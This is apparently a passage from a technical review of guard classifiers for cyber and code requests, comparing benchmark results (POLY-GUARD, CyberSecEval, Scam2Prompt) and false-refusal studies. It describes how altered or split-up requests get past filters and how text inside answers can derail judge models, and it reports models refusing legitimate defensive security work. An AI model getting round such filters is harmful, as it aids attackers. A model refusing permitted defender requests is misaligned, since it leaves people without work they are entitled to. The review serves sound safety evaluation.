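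The reduction reflects only how well Llama Guard 3 caught requests that had already got past Llama 3's safety training, which are unusually hard cases. Its recall on all malicious prompts could well be higher. But only the harder cases matter to an operator deciding whether to add the filter, because Llama 3 would have refused the others anyway.

Compliance fell to zero for abuse of code interpreters, but the test and the classifier had a lot in common. According to Young and Moody, the second version of CyberSecEval introduced 500 interpreter prompts, 100 in each of five categories. Two of those categories, privilege escalation and container escape, are also examples in Meta's definition of S14, the category it trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise. Llama Guard 3 did make mistakes with this kind of material on the internal test described in its model card.

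Wan and colleagues sent each prompt once, without jailbreaks or retries after a refusal. A determined attacker would use both. The results are therefore best read as the effect of one filter on one generation of models when users make little effort to get around refusals.

### POLY-GUARD and its matched pairs

POLY-GUARD tests the classifiers without another model in between. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules from them and had language models write examples that break each rule. The full benchmark has more than 100,000 items. They cover eight domains, including finance, law and education, and two of the eight are relevant here.

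The Cyber domain has 8,189 items. Nearly half concern attack techniques from ATT&CK, and another 2,310 concern fourteen types of malware, such as ransomware and keyloggers. The rest cover phishing, the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and misuse of code interpreters. The Code domain has 1,790 items, 734 on insecure code and 1,056 on biased code, such as a program that sets salaries partly by religion.

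Models with little or no safety training generated the harmful items. A model then turned harmful items into safe ones with as few changes as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but giving the text a protective or educational purpose. For example, a request to write a keylogger might become a request to detect one. Half the items are harmful and half are safe. A classifier that only reacts to words like "keylogger" should flag both versions and show a high false positive rate.

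The researchers ran all 19 classifiers with their default settings and recorded only their verdicts. Some of the classifiers are commercial services that outsiders cannot download. This table gives the overall results for the two domains, in percent.

| Classifier | Cyber F1 | Cyber recall | Code F1 | Code recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 61.9 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 19.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 51.0 | 36.0 |
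| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51.8 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81.6 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26.8 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 51.3 | 51.9 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| MDJudge 1 (OpenSafetyLab) | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 56.5 | 45.0 |
| WildGuard | 80.2 | 86.2 | 55.0 | 50.3 |
| Aegis Permissive (NVIDIA) | 76.8 | 64.1 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
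| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 85.6 | 80.8 | 63.5 | 56.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.0 | 90.0 | 63.8 | 54.6 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 87.7 | 89.5 | 64.0 | 50.9 |
| OpenAI text moderation (service) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI omni moderation (service) | 59.1 | 46.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Azure Content Safety (service) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (service) | 80.2 | 79.7 | 44.3 | 37.4 |
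| LLM Guard (runs on GPT-4o) | 83.9 | 90.2 | 49.0 | 33.1 |

On Cyber, the best classifiers have a recall of about 90%. Meta's Llama Guard 2 catches more than the newer Llama Guard 3 8B or Llama Guard 4. Granite Guardian does well even though it has no default category for cyber harm. On Code, no classifier reaches a recall of 60%.

F1 is a poor guide to some of these rows. Suppose a classifier ignores the text and flags items at random with probability *p*. On a set that is half harmful, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is *p*, which gives:

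F1 = *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.5)

A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than any score in the Code column. One that flags 45% of items at random gets about 47%. Llama Guard 3 1B behaves much like the random classifier, since on malware requests alone it flagged 45.8% of the harmful ones and 45.6% of the safe ones.

The 1B version has an average F1 of 0.485 across all eight domains, against 0.423 for the 8B version, and Kang and colleagues cite this as evidence that smaller classifiers sometimes do better. On Code, one of the domains where the 1B version scores higher, the false positive rates suggest another explanation. The 8B version flags few items there but is almost always right about them, and flagging so few lowers F1 more than guessing does.

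ShieldGemma's results are even less trustworthy. The 2B version flagged every request about attack techniques, harmful or safe, but none of the malware requests. A classifier that responded to the content of the requests would probably not do both, so a fault in how the test ran the model seems more likely than a real difference in ability.

### Results by type of attack

POLY-GUARD's appendix breaks down the Cyber results by subject and reports requests alone separately from requests shown with an answer. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

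| Classifier and input | Attack techniques | Malware | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, request | 66.0 / 1.0 | 63.0 / 0.7 | 21.6 / 1.5 | 34.5 / 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 1, with answer | 63.7 / 0.2 | 64.5 / 0.2 | 40.7 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 2, request | 77.0 / 1.0 | 81.1 / 3.0 | 83.4 / 38.7 | 92.5 / 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 2, with answer | 79.7 / 1.2 | 82.5 / 2.8 | 87.4 / 4.5 | 92.9 / 2.1 |
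| Llama Guard 3 8B, request | 63.3 / 0.1 | 71.4 / 0.4 | 52.3 / 4.5 | 68.3 / 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with answer | 63.2 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 0.4 | 71.9 / 0.0 | 82.8 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, request | 57.7 / 0.1 | 63.1 / 0.6 | 74.9 / 29.7 | 77.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama Guard 4, with answer | 70.4 / 0.2 | 77.3 / 1.9 | 87.4 / 1.0 | 86.6 / 0.1 |
| WildGuard, request | 71.6 / 1.5 | 79.8 / 11.1 | 74.4 / 34.7 | 97.1 / 45.8 |
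| WildGuard, with answer | 74.8 / 0.5 | 81.6 / 9.5 | 88.4 / 52.3 | 98.6 / 48.7 |
| Granite Guardian 5B, request | 83.8 / 2.3 | 83.2 / 11.5 | 89.5 / 50.3 | 96.9 / 45.1 |
| Granite Guardian 5B, with answer | 82.4 / 0.5 | 81.2 / 5.4 | 95.0 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 0.1 |

As an input filter for plain malware requests, Llama Guard 4 does about as well as the first Llama Guard (63.1% against 63.0%), and it does worse on attack techniques. Its higher overall score comes from phishing and vulnerabilities, and from items that include an answer. Kang and colleagues cite cybersecurity as an example of progress in the series, because F1 in that category rose from 0.472 to 0.797 between the first and fourth versions. But those items imitate Instagram posts, and requests to a coding assistant for ransomware are not the main concern on that platform.

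Llama Guard 4 has low recall on attack requests, but its false positive rate is only 0.1%. An operator who reads the classifier's score could therefore set a lower threshold and would probably catch more of these requests before false alarms became a burden. POLY-GUARD used only the default verdicts, so it does not show how many more a lower threshold would catch.

The balance between catches and false alarms depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests ask for malware and the rest resemble POLY-GUARD's safe malware items. Llama Guard 4 would catch 63 of the 100 and flag about 59 harmless requests. WildGuard would catch 80 and flag about 1,100. Both would raise fewer false alarms in practice, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests than this benchmark, but WildGuard's 17 extra catches might still come with many more false alarms.

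On phishing and vulnerabilities, several classifiers seem to recognise the subject better than the intent. Granite Guardian 5B flagged 97% of harmful phishing requests, but also 45% of safe ones. Some of these false positives may be due to the labels. POLY-GUARD's instructions for making safe items allow purposes such as awareness and education, so a "safe" item could plausibly be a request for a sample phishing email to use in staff training. That email would work just as well on a real victim, so an operator might want the request flagged even though the labels make flagging it an error.

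Of the 14 classifiers with an F1 of at least 0.1 on the Cyber domain, 13 did better on items that included an answer as well as a request. Granite Guardian's false positive rate on phishing falls from 45.1% to 0.1% when it is given the answer, presumably because the answer clears up ambiguity in the request. WildGuard, by contrast, flags nearly half of the safe phishing items with or without the answer, and its false positive rate on vulnerabilities rises from 34.7% to 52.3% when the answer is included.

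#### The missing interpreter results

The appendix has a fifth column, for misuse of code interpreters, but its figures are identical to the phishing figures for all 19 classifiers, with and without answers. The phishing results were almost certainly copied into this column by mistake, because one of the figures, a false positive rate of 99.9%, is impossible for the interpreter items. The benchmark has only 302 of them, so even if all were safe, one correct verdict would lower the rate from 100% to 99.7%. The phishing set has 1,462 items, half of them safe, and 730 wrong verdicts out of 731 give 99.9%.

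The mistake also slightly changes the overall scores. Llama Guard 4's recall of 75.9% is the plain average of the ten Cyber figures in the appendix, so phishing counts twice. Without the repeated column, it would be 74.3%. The same correction lowers Llama Guard 3 8B from 69.8% to 68.4% and Llama Guard 2 from 86.2% to 84.6%. More seriously, POLY-GUARD, as published, has no usable measurement of how well Llama Guard's S14 category works on unaltered requests. Meta's own tests remain the main evidence for it.

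### Why recall collapses on code

The overall Code score combines results for biased code, such as a hiring program that discriminates, and insecure code, which lets attackers in. Classifiers that catch one kind often miss the other. Each cell again gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Classifier | Biased code, request | Insecure code, request | Insecure code, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
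| Llama Guard 2 | 42.1 / 0.4 | 21.8 / 1.9 | 25.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11.6 / 0.2 | 6.0 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.7 / 0.0 | 30.5 / 4.9 | 56.4 / 28.3 |
| WildGuard | 88.1 / 12.3 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 13.9 / 0.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 87.9 / 8.5 | 19.6 / 1.1 | 27.3 / 1.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 78.4 / 12.9 | 43.3 / 6.5 | 21.8 / 5.2 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 27.3 / 0.0 | 31.3 / 27.5 | 71.1 / 60.0 |

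WildGuard and Aegis Defensive owe their respectable Code scores almost entirely to biased code. On insecure code they miss most of the harmful items.

Much of this comes from how Kang and colleagues wrote the insecure-code items. They took weaknesses from the CWE Top 25 and from OWASP's list of the ten main risks to web applications. For each weakness, a language model wrote a function with the flaw hidden in it and a description from which another coding model could reproduce the function. The description had to avoid every word that might hint at danger, including "insecure", "weak" and "malicious", so it reads like an ordinary request for code, much like the one for the customer search.

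"Safe" is arguably the right verdict on such a request alone. POLY-GUARD labels it unsafe because of the code another model is likely to write in response. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall of 6% therefore reflects what its hazard categories cover, and is only weak evidence that it fails to apply them.

Low recall is more telling when the classifier can see the code. An operator who used Llama Guard 3 to check for vulnerable code would miss 97% of these examples. Llama Guard 4 catches 56%, which is surprising for a classifier without a category for accidental flaws, but it also flags 28% of the safe items, so its alerts are informative but unreliable. A third of them are false on this set, where half the items are vulnerable, and about 80% would be false in a codebase where one function in ten has a flaw. Bedrock Guardrail has higher recall, but its alerts are even less reliable because it flags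 60% of the safe items.

### When someone alters the request

Kang and colleagues also altered harmful items to get them past five of the strongest classifiers. They used only items that all five had flagged in their original form. The table gives the percentage of altered items that each classifier labelled safe.

| Classifier | Attack techniques | Malware | Vulnerabilities | Phishing | Interpreter misuse | Biased code | Insecure code |
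|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 18.5 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| LLM Guard | 48.3 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 6.0 | 99.3 | 84.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 49.4 | 57.4 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 30.8 | 69.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 68.1 | 51.5 | 62.9 | 68.0 | 35.3 | 78.9 | 92.3 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 79.9 | 67.9 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 |

Granite Guardian 5B was among the best classifiers on unaltered requests but is the weakest on altered ones. It flagged nearly half of all safe phishing requests, yet it missed 97% of the altered phishing items. WildGuard misses far fewer altered requests in every category except insecure code. An operator who compared the two by F1 alone would choose Granite Guardian without seeing this difference.

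Every rate in the insecure-code column matches a whole number of items out of 13, which suggests a very small sample. That is expected, because so few of these requests were flagged by all five classifiers in the first place. The appendix and the main text also disagree. The main text gives Aegis Defensive an overall rate of about 77% for the Cyber domain, but its highest rate in any Cyber category is 69.3%, and no average of the categories can exceed that. MDJudge 2's rates have the same problem. The large gaps between classifiers are probably real despite these errors, but differences of a few points are not meaningful.

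None of the five is a Llama Guard model, so the table gives no direct estimate for Meta's classifiers.

### Software or explanation

Neither CyberSecEval's score nor POLY-GUARD's tables separate requests for an explanation from requests for a working program. A classifier with 60% recall could therefore miss four in ten requests of each kind, or it could catch nearly every request for an explanation and miss most requests for a working program, which would be more dangerous.

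The mix of requests for software and requests for explanations varies widely between collections. Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon* sorted the prompts in eight of them. In ASTRA, MalwareBench, RedCode and RMCBench, 2,946 of 2,948 prompts ask for software, compared with 702 of 1,820 in the part of CySecBench that the paper used. A hypothetical guard classifier that catches 90% of requests for explanations and 60% of requests for software would therefore score 60% on ASTRA and 78% on that part of CySecBench.

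Coding models refuse requests for explanations more often than matching requests for code. Guard classifiers might have the same gap if their makers trained them mostly on conversations in prose, but whether they do is unknown. An operator could find out by running Young and Moody's labelled prompts through a classifier and computing recall separately for requests for explanations and requests for code. Young and Moody's collection does not yet include CyberSecEval, but they list it as a candidate for a later version.

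Their work also tested a real filter by accident. They reached one of their five judge models through a hosting provider, which refused 123 of the 6,675 prompts on policy grounds. Of those 123, 115 came from a single general collection of 520 harmful requests, which covers weapons, fraud and disinformation as well as malware. The provider blocked only 1 of RMCBench's 473 requests for malicious code and none of ASTRA's 1,995. This is consistent with a filter tuned to general harm and much less to code, but it is only a hint, because each prompt arrived inside an instruction to classify it, which may have made the filter less likely to block it.

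Comparing scores across collections is also risky because their labels may be unreliable. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections and found that none reports a standard statistic for how well independent raters agreed on its refusal labels. CyberSecEval's hand check measures whether the judge agrees with the researchers, not whether independent raters agree with each other. Judges also vary in how often they match human labels. On MalwareBench, GPT-4o agreed with experts' labels about 80% of the time, and two other models agreed less than 70% of the time. POLY-GUARD avoids the need for a judge by giving each item the label of the instruction that produced it, but this mislabels any item that doesn't match its instruction.

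### Newer classifiers

POLY-GUARD covers classifiers up to Llama Guard 4. It does not include Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral or the NVIDIA classifiers that have a separate Malware category. Several comparisons from 2026 cover newer models, but their main scores measure harm in general, and cybercrime is at most one subject among many.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces small open classifiers and reports the highest averages among the open models it compares on seven sets of harmful prompts. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about an AI chip, also tests guard classifiers. The strongest overall is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which outperforms the much larger Llama Guard 4 on both prompts and responses. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers on prompts, written reasoning and final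 answers. The classifiers differ widely in how they balance missed harm against false alarms, and some block large amounts of safe content.

These rankings may not carry over to cyber requests. In POLY-GUARD, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 83.5% on Cyber and 5.3% on requests that would break the EU's AI Act. Whether seeing the answer helps also seems to depend on the subject. On the three benchmarks in *HaloGuard 2.0* that label both prompts and responses, responses are harder to classify. But in POLY-GUARD's Cyber domain, nearly every classifier did better when it could see the answer. This may be because cyber requests are more ambiguous. A request to demonstrate a known vulnerability could come from an attacker or a defender, while harmful prompts in general benchmarks tend to state what the user wants.

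Kang and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can run the newer classifiers on the same Cyber items. For classifiers that take a written policy, someone would first have to write one, and the scores would depend on that policy as well as on the model.

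## Harmful code produced by innocent-looking requests

CyberSecEval tests only requests with an openly malicious purpose because some code, such as the home-directory encryption script described by Bhatt and colleagues, can be used equally well to protect privacy or to run a ransomware attack. It therefore leaves out innocent-looking requests that produce harmful code. Guard classifiers do very badly on these. In one test, NVIDIA's classifier flagged only 8 of 3,441 programs that contained addresses of scam sites.

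Sometimes a program's purpose is clear from the code itself. A script that encrypts files, deletes backups and displays a demand for payment has few legitimate uses. But the encryption code alone may not show who owns the machine or who will hold the key.

### Honest requests that lead to scam sites

In November 2024, a user with an honest purpose lost cryptocurrency after running code that ChatGPT wrote. The first scripts were harmless. The user then named a legitimate trading platform that had no official interface for automated trading, and ChatGPT supplied a scammer's address instead. The user's wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the final run. The scammers had posted documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust, where it could also end up in training data.

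Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to measure how often this happens:

1. They took about 307,000 addresses from two databases of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that they could still read.
2. Language models read the visible text of each page and wrote programming requests that the page might seem to answer.
3. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 wrote code for the requests.
4. Three detection services checked every web address in the code. A program counted as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

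The 265,000 requests produced just over a million programs, of which about 44,000 were malicious. The malicious share averaged 4.24% across the combinations of models and ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%.

The rate should be much lower in everyday work, because every request in the study began with a scam page. Of the 3,150 requests that drew malicious code from all four models, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address or domain. In those cases the models failed to warn the user, but the user chose the site. In the other 1,159 cases the models supplied the address, which is more worrying. The two groups can be hard to separate. In the paper's worked example, the request names a Bitcoin mixing service, which hides where coins came from, and the models wrote code that calls an address at that service.

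The researchers reviewed all 1,159 of these requests and a random 400 of the others. They removed 182 that were not real coding tasks and published the remaining 1,377 as a benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench. About half concern cryptocurrency, and the rest include online shops, web scraping and connections to outside services. The researchers then tested seven models released in 2025 on the benchmark.

| Model | Malicious code, % of all requests | Refused, % of all requests | Malicious, % of completed programs |
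|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 40.2 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 1.3 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 0.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6 | 0.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3 | 0.9 | 47.9 |

These are stress-test rates, since every request had already led four earlier models to produce malicious code. They still show that a new generation of models from several companies has the same problem.

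Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was not statistically significant. The refusals are also a drawback, because human reviewers had judged these requests to be ordinary development work. Young and Moody include the benchmark in their collection for measuring compliance with malicious-code requests. Scoring models on that collection by refusals alone would reward them for turning away honest developers, including those whose requests could be met with safe code.

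### What the guard classifiers caught

Chen and colleagues ran their main filter test with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open framework for placing checks around a model, and the classifier Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. They added a 24th category, "Use of scam API/website", to the classifier's 23 default categories. They also tested Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Classifier | Requests flagged | Malicious programs flagged | Request and program together |
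|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0 of 1,377 | 8 of 3,441 (0.2%) | No result given |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88 of 1,377 (6.4%) | 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |
| OpenAI moderation | 9 of 1,377 (0.7%) | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 (0.2%) |

(The paper gives two slightly different totals for the malicious programs.)

Passing the requests was arguably correct because nothing was wrong with them, but passing the code was a failure, and the added category did not prevent it. Nemotron Safety Guard put all eight programs it caught under Criminal Planning/Confessions, and the paper reports no detections under the new category. The category probably didn't help because its name describes what to look for but doesn't identify which sites are scams.

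Llama Guard 3 did better but still missed more than 90% of the programs, much as it missed nearly all of POLY-GUARD's insecure code. It's also unclear why it flagged the rest. Every program in the test was malicious, so the results give no false positive rate, and subjects such as Bitcoin mixing may have triggered some of the flags. A fairer test would pair each program with a copy that calls a legitimate service.

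When GPT-4o was given a web search tool and told to withhold any code that contained an unsafe address, its rate of malicious code fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. Sometimes the search found nothing useful, and sometimes the model output the code despite what the search found. Search may be especially weak against scammers who plant their own documentation, because the results can include it.

The starting rate was 50%, even though GPT-4o had originally produced malicious code for every request in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. Selection could also account for part of the drop, because they chose requests that had produced malicious code once, and some of those would produce harmless code on a second attempt even with an unchanged model.

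### Offensive words inside code

Other research tests whether moderation catches harmful content that is plainly visible in code. In *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call code harmful if its names or comments contain harmful words, whatever the program does. A typical request is to rename a variable to an insult. The resulting code is not malicious, but the study shows how easily moderation overlooks harmful text in a program.

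The researchers identified 32 types of refactoring (changes to code that preserve its behaviour) that could introduce harmful words. They combined these with harmless Java programs and 100 harmful words and phrases from 13 categories, including insults, extremism and scams. They gave the resulting requests to GPT-4o mini and four coding models with about 7 billion parameters each.

On average, the models produced the harmful wording without a warning in 65.9% of cases and refused with a warning in 7.5%. In another 26.0% they did neither, often because they failed at the task. CodeLlama produced the harmful wording without a warning least often, in 38.1% of cases, but nearly half its answers contained neither the wording nor a warning, so its low rate was partly due to failing at the task. When the request was to insert a comment, the models refused with a warning more often, in 20.5% of cases,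 but produced the harmful wording without a warning at about the same rate.

In the proposed fix, the model can call a tool before it writes code. The tool checks whether a word is harmful by querying the same model separately, and the model refuses if the answer is yes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, refusals with a warning rose from 5.9% to 34.5%, which is the "483.76%" improvement in the abstract. Silent harmful output fell much less, from 71.8% to 49.4%, and the results for comments hardly changed. About a fifth of the new refusals replaced answers that had contained no harmful wording. The evaluation used only harmful words, so it does not show how often the check would block an innocent name.

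*Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) moved the check into the coding model's own reasoning. The model audits the wording of the request, then reviews the task before writing code. Across six models, this raised a combined score for working code, clean wording and warnings to between 1.32 and 3.42 times the baseline. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning barely improved safety.

Both fixes rely on evidence in the request, so they would not help with the encryption script or the scam address, where the deciding facts are outside it.

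### Facts that the code does not contain

Detecting a link to a scam site requires knowing the reputation of the web address, which the code itself doesn't show. Chen and colleagues recommended checking every address in generated code with detection services, and at the time they knew of no production model that did so.

Such a check depends on how quickly the services find new scams. When requests named no scam site, the models still produced addresses at 1,853 malicious domains, and 1,105 were missing from the two databases the study started with. Other services recognised them, so combining several lists helps. An address that no service has listed yet would still pass, and the study would have counted that code as harmless.

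In the stolen wallet case, the script sent a private key to an outside service, which Chen and colleagues call a fundamental security violation. A rule against sending private keys over the network would have stopped the script without any knowledge of the address. The same rule would not stop code that makes an ordinary payment to a fake shop.

The missing fact about the encryption script's deployment is whether the person running it has the right to encrypt those files. The operator may know this, for example because the assistant works only on the user's own laptop, but the classifier has this information only if the operator supplies it.

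Running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, would show which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. This can expose behaviour that is hard to see in the source. But some malicious programs act only under certain conditions, which a short run may not meet. The encryption script also behaves the same way for its owner as for an intruder, so a record of its behaviour does not show whether the person running it has permission.

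### Language models as judges of malicious code

General language models have more programming knowledge than most guard classifiers, and several groups have tried using them to judge code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for the weakest model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most models caught nearly all the malicious packages but raised many false alarms, and precision was below 0.5 in 51% of configurations.

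This part of the study used only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so a single mistake could change a score substantially. One coding model's F1 rose from 0 to 1.0 when the researchers changed only the temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers. Precision would also be lower on Python's public package index, which Ryan and colleagues estimate holds about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. A judge that caught every malicious file in the test with 50% precision would have a precision of about 11% there.

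The models did worse when they had to identify what made a package malicious. They missed 29% of shell commands, which are visible in the code, but 84% of cases where a package sent data to a suspicious domain. The researchers say such misses happen because some indicators can only be recognized with outside knowledge or a judgement about the author's intent. They write that if code does what its documentation describes, a language model cannot tell a legitimate feature from a malicious one.

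*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by showing its language-model judge less code. The system finds operations that could do damage, such as running a command or sending data, and gives the judge only the functions connected to them. F1 ranged from 91.0% to 96.3% across five programming languages.

The researchers also ran the system on 120,000 GitHub repositories with suspicious signs of popularity, at a cost of $338. It flagged 1,553, and security researchers reviewed them all:

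- 564 were malicious.
- 502 were false alarms, mostly borderline software or honest tools that behave like malware, such as programs for managing computers remotely.
- 487 described themselves as security research, penetration testing or malware collections, so the reviewers excluded them.

The last group shows the limits of judging code alone, because the reviewers excluded it based on the description. An attacker could write the same description. The system also missed malicious code outside the code it examined, such as in a package the program installs or a separate script it starts.

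Looking up outside facts can fill some of these gaps. In *LLM as a Judge*, Burton, Shala and Das of the security company Trend Micro asked GPT-4 whether an answer recommended a nonexistent software package. GPT-4 missed an invented Python package whose name belongs to a tool for the Julia language. Such mistakes are dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. The researchers' solution was to extract package names and look them up in the official registry. This confirms that a package exists, but not that it is safe. They also found that text in an answer could make a judge role-play instead of evaluating the answer. A judge of code therefore has to treat all its input, including comments, as untrusted.

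### Tasks split across messages

A filter that checks each message alone can also miss a harmful task that a user has split into harmless-looking parts. *MOCHA* (2025), a study of coding models, concludes that an effective defence has to track how intent builds up over a conversation. Llama Guard classifies only the last message, so operators who rely on it for long coding sessions should test whether it takes the earlier messages into account.

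## False alarms in legitimate security work

Filters also block legitimate requests from people defending systems. In Meta's 2024 tests, Llama Guard 3 blocked 2% of harmless security prompts when it checked only the answers, and 10% when it also checked the requests. In most products nearly all requests are harmless, so even with a 1% false positive rate, most of a filter's alarms can be false.

### Why defenders sound like attackers

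Someone investigating a break-in and someone writing malware both need to know how a malicious program survives a restart. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off ways into a machine), and none about reading logs.

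The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. But these figures imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words, so nearly nine in ten refusals were for requests without them. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from the text, attack words and claims of permission worked little better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning worked much better. The models apparently reacted to a request's general resemblance to an attack, which a defender can't remove by avoiding a few words.

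Claiming permission made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When those claims were removed, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%, though some of the drop may be chance, since a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second try. Attackers also make such claims. The malicious requests in ASTRA, one of the collections that Young and Moody sorted, are presented as penetration tests, compliance audits and security research.

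Safety training can also introduce this problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined a model trained to resist instructions hidden in outside text. The model wrongly refused 45–65% of harmless security passages containing trigger words such as "bypass", but only 3.3–6.7% of other passages with trigger words. The test had 61 passages, so the exact rates are uncertain.

None of these models is a guard classifier, but guard classifiers show a similar weakness in POLY-GUARD. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests about attack techniques but 38.7% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities.

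### The CyberSecEval false refusal benchmark

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, added harmless prompts to Meta's benchmark to measure what refusal training costs. The prompts are borderline: they concern security and may look malicious to a model, but show no harmful intent. The set has 750 of them, according to *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training safer coding models. The score is:

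false refusal rate = harmless prompts refused as unsafe ÷ all harmless prompts

Several models refused fewer than 15% of the harmless security questions, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. It had also seemed much safer than earlier Code Llama models on the attack prompts, but its high refusal rate makes that result less impressive, since a model that refuses most harmless security questions will also refuse many attacks.

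In July 2024 Wan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on the 750 harmless prompts. Without the filter, Llama 3 refused almost none of them. The refusal rate rose to 2% (about 15 prompts) with Llama Guard 3 filtering the output, and to 10% (about 75) with it filtering both the input and the output.

Wan and colleagues reported that the two-sided setup, which had 10% false refusals, halved harmful help. They didn't report the reduction for the setup with 2% false refusals, so an operator who prefers that setup can't tell from their results how much of the protection would remain.

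### Why input filtering costs more

Meta measured all three setups on general prompts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The figures below are for English and show changes relative to Llama 3 405B with no filter.

| What Llama Guard 3 checks | Harmful answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Answers | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These percentages are relative. If the model alone wrongly refused 4 harmless requests in 100, it would refuse about 8 with input filtering and 5 with output filtering. Output filtering therefore gave almost the same protection with about a quarter of the extra refusals. It also raised false refusals less than input filtering did in each of the seven other languages Meta tested.

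The main reason is probably that an answer clears up ambiguity in the request, as POLY-GUARD's results suggested. If an analyst asks how keyloggers hide from antivirus software and the assistant explains how to detect them, an output filter can take that explanation into account. Meta also found that requests were much harder to label than answers, for both people and language models, so the training examples for input filtering may contain more mistakes.

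Output filtering is less accurate on tool use, which includes code interpreters, than on ordinary text. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 on answers, the false positive rate was 4.0% for ordinary English text and 17.6% for tool use. A filter on a coding assistant that runs its own code may therefore raise more false alarms than the results for general conversation suggest.

### Newer tests of open classifiers

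More recent tests cover newer classifiers but use general prompts, so they don't replace Meta's 2024 figures for security work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models wrongly flagged only 1–3% of the harmless prompts, mostly because they rarely flagged anything, and they caught just 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 8.8% and caught 82.0%.

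False alarm rates can differ widely even on prompts from the same collection, such as OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding an 8-billion-parameter guard model raised false refusals on 400 OR-Bench prompts from 16% to 35%. The two papers used different samples and perhaps different classifiers, so neither figure reliably predicts the rate for another system.

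A good result on general prompts may not carry over to specialist ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Their low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones, which are the kind security staff make.

### When malicious requests are rare

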